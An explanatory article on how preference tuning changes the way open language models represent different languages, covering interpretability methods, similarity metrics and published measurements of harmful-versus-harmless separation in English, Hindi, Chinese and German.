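# How preference tuning changes the way open language models represent different languages

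## Hidden states, languages and the stages of training

A language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers of open models, whose parameters anyone may download, often publish two versions. The base model has only been pretrained on a very large body of text. The tuned model, usually labelled "chat" or "instruct", has been trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Much of that further training uses English examples, but people use tuned models in dozens of languages, and a model that learned to refuse a request in English may not refuse it in Hindi. Researchers can run the same sentences through both versions and compare their internal vectors to see whether tuning brought the representations of different languages closer together, moved them further apart or left them where they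 were.

### From token to hidden state

The sentence "The girl is drinking water" translates into Hindi as लड़की पानी पी रही है (*laṛkī pānī pī rahī hai*, word for word "girl water drinking is"). A tokenizer first cuts each sentence into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Hindi usually yields more fragments, because tokenizers built on mostly English text contain few whole Hindi words. The model then looks up a vector for each token. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

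Each layer adds something to the vector. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, write the step as

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $j$, and $f_j$ is the layer's own computation. It consists of an attention step over the tokens up to and including $i$, followed by a feed-forward network. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $U$ to give every token in the vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

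A hidden state depends only on the current token and the tokens before it. At "water" it can therefore hold information about the whole English sentence, whereas at पानी ("water") the model has not yet processed the Hindi verb for drinking. For this reason, researchers who compare translations tend to use the last token of a sentence or an average over all its tokens. The two sentences have no words in common and start from unrelated vectors, so the layers must produce any similarity that appears later.

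### The shared middle

In most multilingual models that researchers have examined, the hidden states of translations start far apart, draw closer in the middle layers and separate again before output. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, traced this in LLaMA3-8B with 1,000 parallel questions in each of five languages. They plotted the hidden state of each question's final token along the two directions of greatest variation. In the early layers, English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean formed separate language clusters (groups of hidden states that lie together because their texts share a language). These clusters converged towards the middle layers and separated again at the end. Dutch and Italian stayed near English at every depth, while Japanese and Korean never fully joined the rest. Hindi, which has its own script and puts the verb at the end, would presumably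 behave more like Japanese, though Tezuka and Inoue did not test it.

Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlignX*, saw the same shape in LLaMA3 and named it "align-then-diverge". Here "align" means that translations' hidden states lie close together. Work on training uses the word differently, as when Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write of fine-tuning models to align with human preferences. With both meanings in use, a sentence such as "alignment training weakened alignment" would be ambiguous. From here on, "alignment" means only training toward intended behaviour, and "cross-lingual similarity" means the closeness of translations' hidden states, even where the original papers call it "cross-lingual alignment".

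Languages also separate in the late layers of tuned models. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a 32-language benchmark for forcing a model to answer in a chosen language, locates most language-specific structure in roughly layers 16 to 32 of the tuned models it examines. A simple offset accounts for much of that structure. Adding the difference between two languages' average hidden states to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 90.5 out of 100 for answers in Hindi, on a measure that combines the right language with a relevant reply. Instructing the model in English to answer in Hindi scored 52.5.

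That offset persists even in the middle layers. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) averaged the hidden states of parallel Spanish, Portuguese and French sentences in Llama 3.2 1B. About 99 per cent of the sentences were nearest to the average for their own language at the first, middle and last layers. They also trained a classifier to identify a sentence's language from its hidden states. Over 200 languages, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, stayed between 0.88 and 0.91 at every layer. Hindi scored lower, at 0.74 to 0.77, because the classifier confused it with other languages in the same script. Martins and Dunn used a single small model, and both tests would detect a consistent offset between languages even if it were small compared with the variation in meaning. The results still rule out middle layers that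 are free of language information, so the evidence supports only the weaker claim that these layers are more shared across languages.

### English, or no language in particular

Researchers agree less about what the middle layers share. Wendler and colleagues studied Llama-2, whose pretraining text was 89.7 per cent English, using a technique called the logit lens. It multiplies a hidden state from a middle layer by $U$, as though the state had come from the last layer, to find which words score highest. On a prompt that asks for the Chinese translation of French "fleur", the top-scoring words make no sense in the first half of the layers. English "flower" then scores highest, and the Chinese word replaces it only near the end. In the largest version, with 80 layers, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70.

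Wendler and colleagues proposed a "concept space" that lies nearer to English words than to the words of other languages. This is a weaker claim than that the model translates into English and back. They chose it because much of each middle-layer hidden state points in directions that hardly affect the word scores, and the lens cannot detect those directions.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied whole sentences instead of single words and concluded that the models' internal representations are centred on English rather than language-neutral. They had four models generate 720 sentences each and checked, word by word, whether the English equivalent had appeared in the logit lens. For Mandarin, it appeared for 41 per cent of words in Aya-23-35B, which has 23 pretraining languages, and for 71 per cent in Gemma-2-27B, whose only listed pretraining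 language is English. English equivalents appeared far more often for nouns and verbs than for articles and prepositions. On this account, a model writing the Hindi sentence would often represent "water" before producing पानी. Schut and colleagues also added vectors to the hidden states to push the output toward a topic. Vectors computed from English text worked better than vectors computed from text in the output language, whereas in a neutral space the source language should have made little difference.

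The dominant language need not be English, however. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study on Japanese, applied the logit lens to Qwen-3 and found many Chinese tokens. The paper warns that evidence from the lens is suggestive, not causal.

Causal evidence comes from activation patching, in which researchers copy a hidden state from one run of a model into another and see how the output changes. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran Llama 2 7B on a prompt that asks for the Italian word for "book" and on another that asks for the Chinese word for "lemon". They copied the last token's hidden state from the "book" run into the "lemon" run, one layer at a time. Copies at early layers changed nothing. At about layers 12 to 16, the model produced the Italian word for "lemon", and at later layers it produced the Italian word for "book".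 The answer's language and meaning therefore enter at different depths, and one can change without the other. When Dumas and colleagues replaced a word's hidden states with an average over several languages, translation improved, which should not happen if the model represents every concept separately in each language. But averaging could also work if the representations had already moved to the same English-leaning form, so this experiment does not show whether the shared form leans towards English or is language-neutral.

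Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, come closest to separating output language from content. They copied hidden states from translations that a base model did well into translations of the same text that it did badly. In Gemma 3 4B, copying a state from a translation into English switched the output to English from about layer 16, whichever sentence the state came from. An average over all sentences also worked. Content began to transfer at layer 17, and the output switched to other target languages only around layers 22 to 24. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order at different depths. The English default is thus a separate component from the content. Qian and Scherrer tested no tuned models, so their results don't show whether tuning strengthens that default.

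Some of the common structure arises without any English. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had each learned from a single language. On a similarity score with a maximum of 1, parallel sentences averaged 0.78 across 36 language pairs, against 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the pairing. Using a rotation fitted on parallel sentences, they inserted an English model's hidden state into a German model and, in most cases, changed its answer to a factual question. The rotation was needed because the models' hidden states form a similar shape but are positioned differently. Together, these findings are best read as showing that the middle layers carry meaning in a largely common form, with a lean toward whichever language dominated pretraining.

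On either view, training in English could also affect how a model handles Hindi. Dumas and colleagues say that language-neutral representations in the base model would explain why instruction and safety tuning in English alone generalises to other languages.

### What each training stage optimises

Pretraining produces this arrangement by training the model only to predict the next token. It adjusts all layers together so that the final hidden state at each position supports that prediction. The model receives no labels matching लड़की to "girl". It can gain some competence in a language that makes up only a small share of a large corpus. Chinese was 0.13 per cent of Llama-2's pretraining text, which still came to 2.6 billion tokens.

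Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the objective and changes the text. Developers now train on example prompts with good answers, again by next-token prediction.

Preference tuning changes the objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from the SFT model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Reinforcement learning then raises the expected score of the model's answers, minus a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can write the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, which removes the need for a separate reward model and for reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

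$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\, m_\theta)\big], \qquad m_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ consists of triples: a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over these triples. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin $m_\theta$ measures how much more strongly the model in training favours the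 preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference does. At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$. The loss falls as the margin grows. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round get more weight in each update.

The formula has no term for language. The prompt and the answers are strings of tokens, so language can enter only through the choice of data, for instance if annotators reject answers in the wrong language. When every triple is in English, the loss is never computed on a Hindi answer, so it neither rewards refusals in Hindi nor directly keeps Hindi behaviour close to that of the reference model. Hindi behaviour can change only because the model uses the same parameters $\theta$ for both languages.

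A first-order calculation gives the size of that change. After one plain gradient step of size $\eta$ on an English pair, the log-probability of a Hindi answer $y'$ to a Hindi prompt $x'$ shifts by approximately

$$\eta\,\beta\,w\,\left\langle \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x),\ \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\right\rangle$$

where $w$ is the weight of the pair and the angle brackets denote an inner product. Consider one weight matrix that takes in a hidden state $h$ (after the usual normalisation). Each token contributes $\delta h^{\top}$ to the gradient, where $\delta$ is the gradient at the matrix's output. An English token and a Hindi token, the latter with $h'$ and $\delta'$, therefore contribute $(\delta\cdot\delta')(h\cdot h')$ to the inner product. If their hidden states point in unrelated directions, the English update passes Hindi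 by. If the hidden states are similar and the two outputs call for similar corrections, the update carries over. Some parameters stay out of reach altogether: the look-up vectors of Hindi tokens receive no gradient from English text, unless the model reuses that table as $U$.

### Three possible outcomes

Suppose a model's preference data include only English examples of refusing a request for a poison to put in a girl's water. The model could handle the same request in Hindi in several ways.

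Preference tuning may move the hidden states for Hindi text closer to those for its English translation than they were in the base model. Each English update would then transfer more fully to Hindi than the last, and refusal rates in the two languages would be nearly equal. If the model's tendency to default to English grows along with the similarity, it may also answer in English, or use English phrasing, more often.

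The languages may instead separate, because tuning changes the region that English text occupies but not the Hindi region. Refusals should then be firm in English, weaker in languages further from it, and weakest in low-resource languages (those with little training text). This prediction depends on which layers the gap widens in, because a wider gap in the last layers, where the output language is determined, could just make the model keep to Hindi more reliably when answering in Hindi.

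Tuning may instead leave the arrangement of languages unchanged and add a new distinction within each one, such as harmful versus harmless. Comparing translations alone would not reveal this change. Harmfulness separation, the distance between the hidden states of harmful and harmless texts within one language, would measure it. Refusal would carry over from English to Hindi to the extent that the shift from harmless to harmful has a similar direction and length in both languages. If the shift were shorter in Hindi, the model would probably refuse a blatant request for poison but miss a veiled one.

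A single model can show more than one of these outcomes at different layers. Its middle layers might come to distinguish harmful from harmless text in the same way for both languages, while its last layers move the representations of the two languages further apart. Measuring only one layer would then miss one of these changes.

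## How to measure whether languages cluster

To tell these outcomes apart, researchers need a score they can compute for both the base model and the tuned model. Several exist, and they can support different conclusions about the same hidden states.

### From parallel text to a score

Researchers start with parallel text, often FLORES-200, a collection of sentences translated into about 200 languages. They pick a layer and a token position, run every sentence through the base model, store the hidden states and compute a score for each pair of languages. They then repeat this with the tuned model and compare each pair's two scores. Philippy, Bernardy and colleagues (2025) followed this procedure for Luxembourgish in *LUXINSTRUCT*. They averaged the last layer's hidden states over each FLORES-200 sentence, then compared Luxembourgish with English, French and German before and after fine-tuning.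 A difference between the two scores is weak evidence that tuning had an effect unless it exceeds the rerun band, the spread between repeated runs of the same training recipe.

Languages separate again before output, so a score from the last layer, though convenient, may tell us little about the middle layers, where languages share representations. Scoring every layer avoids this problem. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*, summarised layers 12 to 24 of a 36-layer model, partly because their training variants differed most in that range. Choosing layers this way makes a difference look larger than it would at layers fixed in advance, though they also published the curves for all layers.

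The token position matters too. English sentences usually end in a full stop and Hindi ones in a danda (।), so their last-token states may differ for reasons unrelated to meaning. Park and colleagues added the same marker after the English and Korean versions of each question and took the hidden state there. Averaging over all tokens also reduces the influence of the final mark, but it gives full weight to early tokens, which carry information about only the start of the sentence. As a compromise, *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2026) weights token $t$ of $n$ by $t/(1+2+\dots+n)$, so that later tokens count for more. Zhou and colleagues computed their scores with plain averages, position-weighted averages and averages over matched words.

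A chat template can create a difference between the original and tuned versions of a model that training did not cause. Tuned models are trained to receive special markers around the user's message, and sometimes a standing instruction in English before it. Suppose a researcher uses the template only for the tuned model and averages the hidden states over every token. The template tokens before the sentence have the same hidden states in both languages, since later tokens cannot affect them. If the averages for an English sentence and its Hindi translation are perpendicular, their cosine is 0. Adding as many template tokens as there are sentence tokens raises the cosine to 0.5 if the template average has the same length as the sentence averages and is perpendicular to both. Running both versions on the same bare text isolates the change in the parameters. But people use the tuned model through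 its template, so it makes sense to repeat the test with the template in both versions, averaging only over the sentence's own tokens.

Base and tuned versions usually share a tokenizer. If a developer changes it, the number of tokens in each sentence changes, and the score can change as well. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, modelled each token's hidden state as a shared vector $\mu$ plus independent noise. Averaging shrinks the noise but leaves $\mu$ intact, so longer sentences have averages closer to $\mu$ and to one another. For two unrelated sentences with $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected cosine is about

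$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho/m}\,\sqrt{1+\rho/n}}, \qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance in each. The settings of their simulation ($d=4096$, $\sigma=1$, $\lVert\mu\rVert=10$) give $\rho\approx 41$. An English sentence of 20 tokens and an unrelated Hindi sentence of 60 would then have an expected cosine of 0.44. If a new tokenizer cut the Hindi sentence to 30 tokens, the cosine would fall to 0.37, and the languages would seem to have moved apart.

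Real differences in length can be larger than that. Yamamoto and colleagues found that inputs to Llama 3.1 8B averaged 83 tokens in English and 601 in Telugu in their test. But the formula gives only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because tokens in a real sentence are not independent. In Mistral-7B, Mitra and Kumar found that the ratio of lengths explained 23 per cent of the variation in averaged cosine for English–French pairs and 33 per cent for English–German pairs. They present this as a reason to doubt that models work through English. This objection does not apply to the logit-lens and patching results described earlier, which do not depend on averaged cosines.

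### Scores for pairs of translations

An example with two dimensions instead of thousands shows how the scores behave. Sentence A has the hidden state (3, 1) in English and (−3, 1) in Hindi, and sentence B has (3, −1) in English and (−3, −1) in Hindi. The first coordinate depends only on the language and the second only on the content. In the formulas below, $u_i$ is the English hidden state of sentence $i$, $v_i$ is the Hindi one, $n$ is the number of sentences, and $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the average English and Hindi hidden states.

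Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and ignores the vectors' lengths. For the two versions of A it is $(-9+1)/10=-0.8$, so the translations look almost opposite. The raw cosine depends on both the language offset and the content, and a single value does not show which produced it.

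Mean-centred cosine removes the offset first. Park and colleagues define it as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(u_i-\bar u,\;v_i-\bar v)$$

The average is computed separately for each language. Subtracting a single average for all the points would change nothing in the example, because that average is already (0, 0). Subtracting each language's own average moves A to (0, 1) and B to (0, −1) in both languages, so the score is 1. This subtraction removes the distance between the languages, so the score would still be 1 if the Hindi points were a thousand units away.

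Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities among sentences in one language with the pattern in the other. Let the rows of $U$ be the centred vectors $u_i-\bar u$ and the rows of $V$ the centred vectors $v_i-\bar v$. In its linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(U,V)=\frac{\lVert V^{\top}U\rVert_F^2}{\lVert U^{\top}U\rVert_F\,\lVert V^{\top}V\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high when sentences that lie close together in English also lie close together in Hindi, even if the two languages use different directions to represent the distinction. Rotating the Hindi points by 90 degrees about their own average moves them to (−4, 0) and (−2, 0). The mean-centred cosine then drops from 1 to 0, while CKA stays at 1. (With only two sentences CKA is always 1, but a rotation leaves it unchanged for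 any number of sentences.)

This property limits what CKA can show about transfer. English and Hindi representations could have a CKA of 1 and still occupy perpendicular directions. By the earlier gradient calculation, an English update would then not carry over to Hindi.

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) state in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* that rotations, reflections and uniform scaling don't change the CKA score. Stretching a single direction does change it, so Mitra and Kumar overstate when they write that CKA is unaffected by any invertible linear map.

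CKA can also be high by chance. For $n$ sentences represented by unrelated random vectors spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, it is about $d/(d+n)$, or 0.80 with 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 sentences. Real hidden states concentrate in fewer directions, which lowers this chance value. Zhou and colleagues measured the chance value by shuffling the sentence pairs. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026), a study of African languages, used an estimator that corrects the bias.

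Translation retrieval accuracy is the share of English sentences whose nearest Hindi hidden state belongs to their own translation:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\,i=\arg\max_j \cos(u_i,v_j)\,\big]$$

The bracket counts 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. In the example, English A has a cosine of −0.8 with Hindi A and −1 with Hindi B, so retrieval succeeds despite the negative values because only the ranking matters. Accuracy therefore cannot show further convergence once every sentence is matched to its translation, and it usually falls when researchers add more candidates. A few hidden states may also be the nearest neighbour of many unrelated sentences. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* includes a variant called CSLS that corrects for such "hubs".

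### Scores for groups

The silhouette score uses group labels instead of translation pairs. For each point $i$, let $a_i$ be the average distance to the other points in its own group and $b_i$ the average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The score is the average over all points of

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

A silhouette near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and one near 0 means that the groups overlap or touch. English A is 2 units from English B, 6 from Hindi A and 6.32 from Hindi B, so its average distance to the Hindi points is 6.16. With language as the label, its silhouette is $(6.16-2)/6.16\approx 0.68$, and by symmetry the other three points have the same value.

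In thousands of dimensions, two languages can be well separated and still have a silhouette near 0. Suppose each language's sentences vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions, and the squared distance between the two languages' averages is a fifth of each language's total variance. The silhouette would be only about 0.05, but the averages would be about 29 standard deviations apart along the line connecting them, and a simple classifier would never confuse the two languages.

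Between-class variance is the part of the total variation that comes from differences between group averages. Papers usually give it as a share:

$$\frac{\sum_c n_c\lVert\mu_c-\mu\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is any hidden state, $\mu$ is the average of all of them, and $\mu_c$ is the average of group $c$, which has $n_c$ members. In the example, the language coordinate contributes 9 to the variance and the content coordinate contributes 1, so the share is 0.9. The share doesn't measure differences in the groups' shapes, so it is 0 if two groups have the same average but very different spreads.

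The Bhattacharyya distance does respond to shape. It measures how little two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ overlap: $D=-\ln\int\sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}\,dx$. For normal distributions in one dimension, with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and variances $\sigma_1^2,\sigma_2^2$, this becomes

$$D=\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}+\frac12\ln\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

If two groups have equal means and variances of 1 and 4, the first term is zero and the second is $\tfrac12\ln(5/4)\approx 0.11$. Two groups that both have variance 1 would have the same distance if their means were 0.94 apart. An increase in the distance after tuning could therefore mean that the groups moved apart, or only that one became more spread out than the other.

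With many dimensions, the formula uses the determinants of the groups' covariance matrices. In *The Hidden Space of Safety*, Verma and Bharadwaj (2025) had 2,500 harmful and 2,500 harmless sentences per language. Each group had fewer sentences than the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B, which makes the determinants zero and leaves the formula without a finite value. They computed the distance on the ten directions of greatest variation, so their values describe only those ten directions.

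### Moving the languages together

Suppose tuning then moves the English points to (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the Hindi points to (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The distance between the language averages falls from 6 units to 2, while each point's content coordinate stays the same.

| Score | Offset of 3 | Offset of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine between translations | −0.8 | 0 |
| Silhouette by language | 0.68 | 0.17 |
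| Between-language share of variance | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Mean-centred cosine | 1 | 1 |
| CKA | 1 | 1 |
| Retrieval accuracy | 100% | 100% |

The scores in the first three rows show that tuning brought English and Hindi together, while those in the last three show no change. Both results are correct, because the first three scores depend on the offset between the languages and the last three depend on how sentences are arranged within each language. A claim that languages "moved together" is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

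### When every vector points roughly the same way

In language models, the hidden states of unrelated texts tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. Holmström and colleagues found that the average cosine between random pairs of hidden states was between 0.86 and 0.99 in the six models they present as typical. A cosine of 0.95 between translations may therefore be no higher than the cosine between two unrelated texts.

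Adding a third coordinate of 20 to all four points of the original example has the same effect. The cosine between the two versions of A rises from −0.8 to 0.956, but the cosine between English A and the unrelated Hindi B is almost as high, at 0.951. Reducing the language offset from 3 to 1 now raises the cosine between the two versions of A only from 0.956 to 0.995, although the languages move as far as before.

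One remedy, used by Yamamoto and colleagues, is to compare the average cosine between translations with the average between different sentences in the same language. If translations score higher, content influences the direction of the hidden states more than language does. Centring also helps because it removes the vector the hidden states share, but a few directions may still vary far more than the rest and dominate the result. Yamamoto and colleagues found that a single direction accounted for 89.6 per cent of the variance at layer 13 of Gemma 3 4B.

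CKA has this weakness too. Across 21 base models, Holmström and colleagues obtained CKA values between 0.58 and 0.73. The smallest BLOOM model scored higher (0.66) than Qwen3-8B (0.63), but when the researchers fine-tuned both models on English tasks and tested them in other languages, Qwen3-8B did much better, averaging 0.67 against 0.44. Mitra and Kumar recommend CKA because it hardly depended on sentence length in their tests. But they computed it only on tokens spelled the same in both languages, sometimes as few as three per sentence pair. Their CKA scores averaged 0.9997, which leaves almost no room to detect a change.

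Interlingual Local Overlap was the score that best predicted this transfer across languages. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*. It takes the nearest neighbours of each hidden state in the full space and combines two measures: how often they include other languages and how many other languages they cover. Its rank correlation with transfer was 0.90, and the association persisted after Holmström and colleagues controlled for model size and family. They left tuned models out of that test, so it's unclear whether a change in the score after tuning would predict a change in transfer.

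The raw cosine is still meaningful when representations are anisotropic, because the inner product that governs how much an update on English text affects Hindi includes the shared direction. But an update acts through that direction on all text in much the same way, whether or not the text is a translation of the training example. Baselines and centring help isolate the part of the similarity that depends on meaning.

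### What a two-dimensional plot hides

Many papers illustrate their results with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions, called components, along which the hidden states vary most. A plot shows only the first two. Verma and Bharadwaj found that the first two components accounted for about half of the variance in Llama 2, so they used ten components for their other scores.

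A plot that captures a higher percentage of the variance may still misrepresent how the languages are arranged. In Qwen3-8B, at the layer that Holmström and colleagues examined, two components held 98 per cent of the variance, but most of the information about language lay in the remaining directions. They also tested a score that projects the hidden states onto the components holding 98 per cent of the variance, then calculates the percentage of tokens that look more typical of another language than of their own. The score was 90 per cent for Qwen3-8B, where the projection kept two dimensions, but 3 per cent for XGLM-4.5B, where it kept 1,702, even though XGLM-4.5B transfers well between languages. Much of this difference therefore came from the projection. Similarly, Yamamoto and colleagues found that the languages in Gemma 3 4B looked mixed in a PCA plot of the original hidden states but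 separated clearly once the researchers extracted the component that carries language.

Distances in before-and-after plots also cannot be compared if researchers fit PCA separately to each model, because the axes of the two plots are then different directions. The alternative method, t-SNE, keeps near neighbours close together, but the gaps between groups have no fixed meaning. Wilie and colleagues used t-SNE for a first look at 31 languages but computed their score in the full space.

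### Clusters by language and clusters by harmfulness

Papers on safety tuning often contain plots that look like the language plots, with two colours that overlap in the base model and separate in the tuned one. But in Verma and Bharadwaj's plots, each panel covers a single language, and the colours mark harmful and harmless sentences. The gap in the Hindi panel shows how far apart the model represents harmful and harmless Hindi sentences, not the distance between Hindi and English.

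The four points can illustrate this too, if A is a harmful sentence and B a harmless one. They are 2 units apart within each language whether the language offset is 3 or 1, so harmfulness separation is the same. But if we pool the languages and compute the silhouette with harmfulness as the label, we get −0.31 at an offset of 3 and 0.17 at an offset of 1. The score rises only because the languages moved closer together. To measure harmfulness separation, researchers therefore need to compute the silhouette one language at a time.

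Conversely, a model that has only learned to separate harmful from harmless prompts can look, on those prompts, like a model in which languages converged. If the offset is again 3 and tuning doubles the harmfulness separation in both languages, A and B lie at (3, 2) and (3, −2) in English and at (−3, 2) and (−3, −2) in Hindi. The language averages have not moved, yet the raw cosine between translations rises from −0.8 to −0.38, and the silhouette by language falls from 0.68 to 0.39. Measuring language similarity on ordinary text such as FLORES-200 reduces the risk of this error.

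## Harmful and harmless text in four languages, before and after tuning

Verma and Bharadwaj examined whether safety tuning affects other languages as strongly as English, and plotted the results with one panel per language. For each of English, Hindi, Chinese and German, they used PCA on the final-layer hidden states of 2,500 toxic and 2,500 non-toxic sentences from public data to measure how separate the two groups were. They took a smaller increase in separation in Hindi than in English as a sign that tuning had enforced safety less strongly in Hindi.

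The seven tuned models were Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Gemma-3, Phi-4 and Llama-Guard-3. Phi-4 had no base version available, so only six can be compared before and after tuning. Llama-Guard-3 is a classifier that Meta fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. The Llama-3.1 chat model has the same base, so the six comparisons use only five base models.

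### Why tuning might separate the two kinds of text

The experiment builds on work in English by Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*. They treat the preferred and rejected answers in the training data as two probability distributions, $\mathcal{D}^+$ and $\mathcal{D}^-$, and show that several tuning methods in effect estimate how far apart these are. For KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from separate good and bad answers instead of pairs, the lowest possible loss is

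$$L_{\text{KTO}}(\theta^*) = 1-\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{D}^+,\mathcal{D}^-)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

Suppose the preferred answer is a refusal for every harmful prompt and a helpful reply for every harmless one. To favour the preferred answer each time, the model has to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Haldar and colleagues prove that, for several tuning methods, a classifier built from the ideal tuned model's answer probabilities would label every prompt correctly. They could not prove this for DPO, but they expect it to hold.

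The theorem concerns the probabilities of answers, so it does not determine how far apart the hidden states must lie, or at which layer. To study this separation, Haldar and colleagues tuned five models with four methods each and compared the Bhattacharyya distance between harmful and harmless prompts with the success rate of adversarial attacks. The correlation was −0.44, so models with a larger distance tended to resist attacks better, but the distance accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. The silhouette score had no significant correlation with attack success. DPO slightly reduced the distance in Mistral-7B, from 2.10 to 2.02, and attacks on the resulting model succeeded 88 per cent of the time. Harmfulness separation is a rough indicator of safe behaviour in English, but this experiment did not test that relationship in Hindi, Chinese or German.

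### The largest gains are in English

Llama-2 changed the most. The gap between the average harmful and the average harmless English sentence accounted for 0.81 per cent of the variance along the first two principal components in the base version and 61.20 per cent in the tuned version. The share rose less in the other languages, by 26.85 percentage points in German, 19.98 in Hindi and 10.09 in Chinese.

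These figures depend on the number of components. With ten, the same model gains about 34 points in English, 17 in German, 6 in Chinese and 5 in Hindi. The English gain is still the largest, but the Hindi gain is only a quarter of the earlier figure and is now smaller than the Chinese one. The table gives Verma and Bharadwaj's Bhattacharyya distances between harmful and harmless sentences over ten components, with the base model before the arrow and the tuned model after it.

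| Model | English | Hindi | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.035 → 2.587 | 0.184 → 0.674 | 0.004 → 0.096 | 0.191 → 0.391 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.304 → 0.837 | 0.031 → 0.175 | 0.021 → 0.023 | 0.081 → 0.077 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.111 → 0.964 | 0.540 → 0.372 | 0.003 → 0.016 | 0.126 → 0.210 |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 0.111 → 0.863 | 0.540 → 0.239 | 0.003 → 0.158 | 0.126 → 0.244 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.165 → 0.605 | 0.506 → 0.152 | 0.006 → 0.018 | 0.049 → 0.198 |
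| Gemma-3 | 0.209 → 1.162 | 1.244 → 0.394 | 0.005 → 0.075 | 0.107 → 0.230 |
| Phi-4 (tuned only) | 1.120 | 0.782 | 0.002 | 0.265 |

The distance between the harmful and harmless groups is easier to interpret as an error rate. If both groups were normal distributions of the same shape, the best possible classifier would mislabel a share $\Phi(-\sqrt{2D})$ of the sentences, where $D$ is the distance and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. By this conversion, tuning Llama-2 reduced the error from 40 to 1 per cent for English, but only from 46 to 33 per cent for Chinese. Guessing would give an error of 50 per cent.

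In all six comparisons, the distance grew most in English in absolute terms, but not always in proportional terms. In Gemma-3, the Chinese distance grew sixteenfold, while the English distance grew less than sixfold. In Qwen-2.5, the Hindi distance grew by a larger factor than the English distance.

But the Chinese ratios are unreliable because most of the starting values are close to the sampling error. If harmful and harmless sentences had identical normal distributions, samples of 2,500 from each would still give a distance of about 0.002 to 0.007 over ten components, depending on whether the calculation includes correlations between components. The Chinese values for four of the five base models lie in that range, and the value for tuned Phi-4 does not exceed it. The final layers of these models hardly distinguish harmful Chinese sentences from harmless ones along the directions measured.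 The small fall for German in Qwen-2.5, from 0.081 to 0.077, is also weak evidence, since the silhouette and the between-class share of variance both rose.

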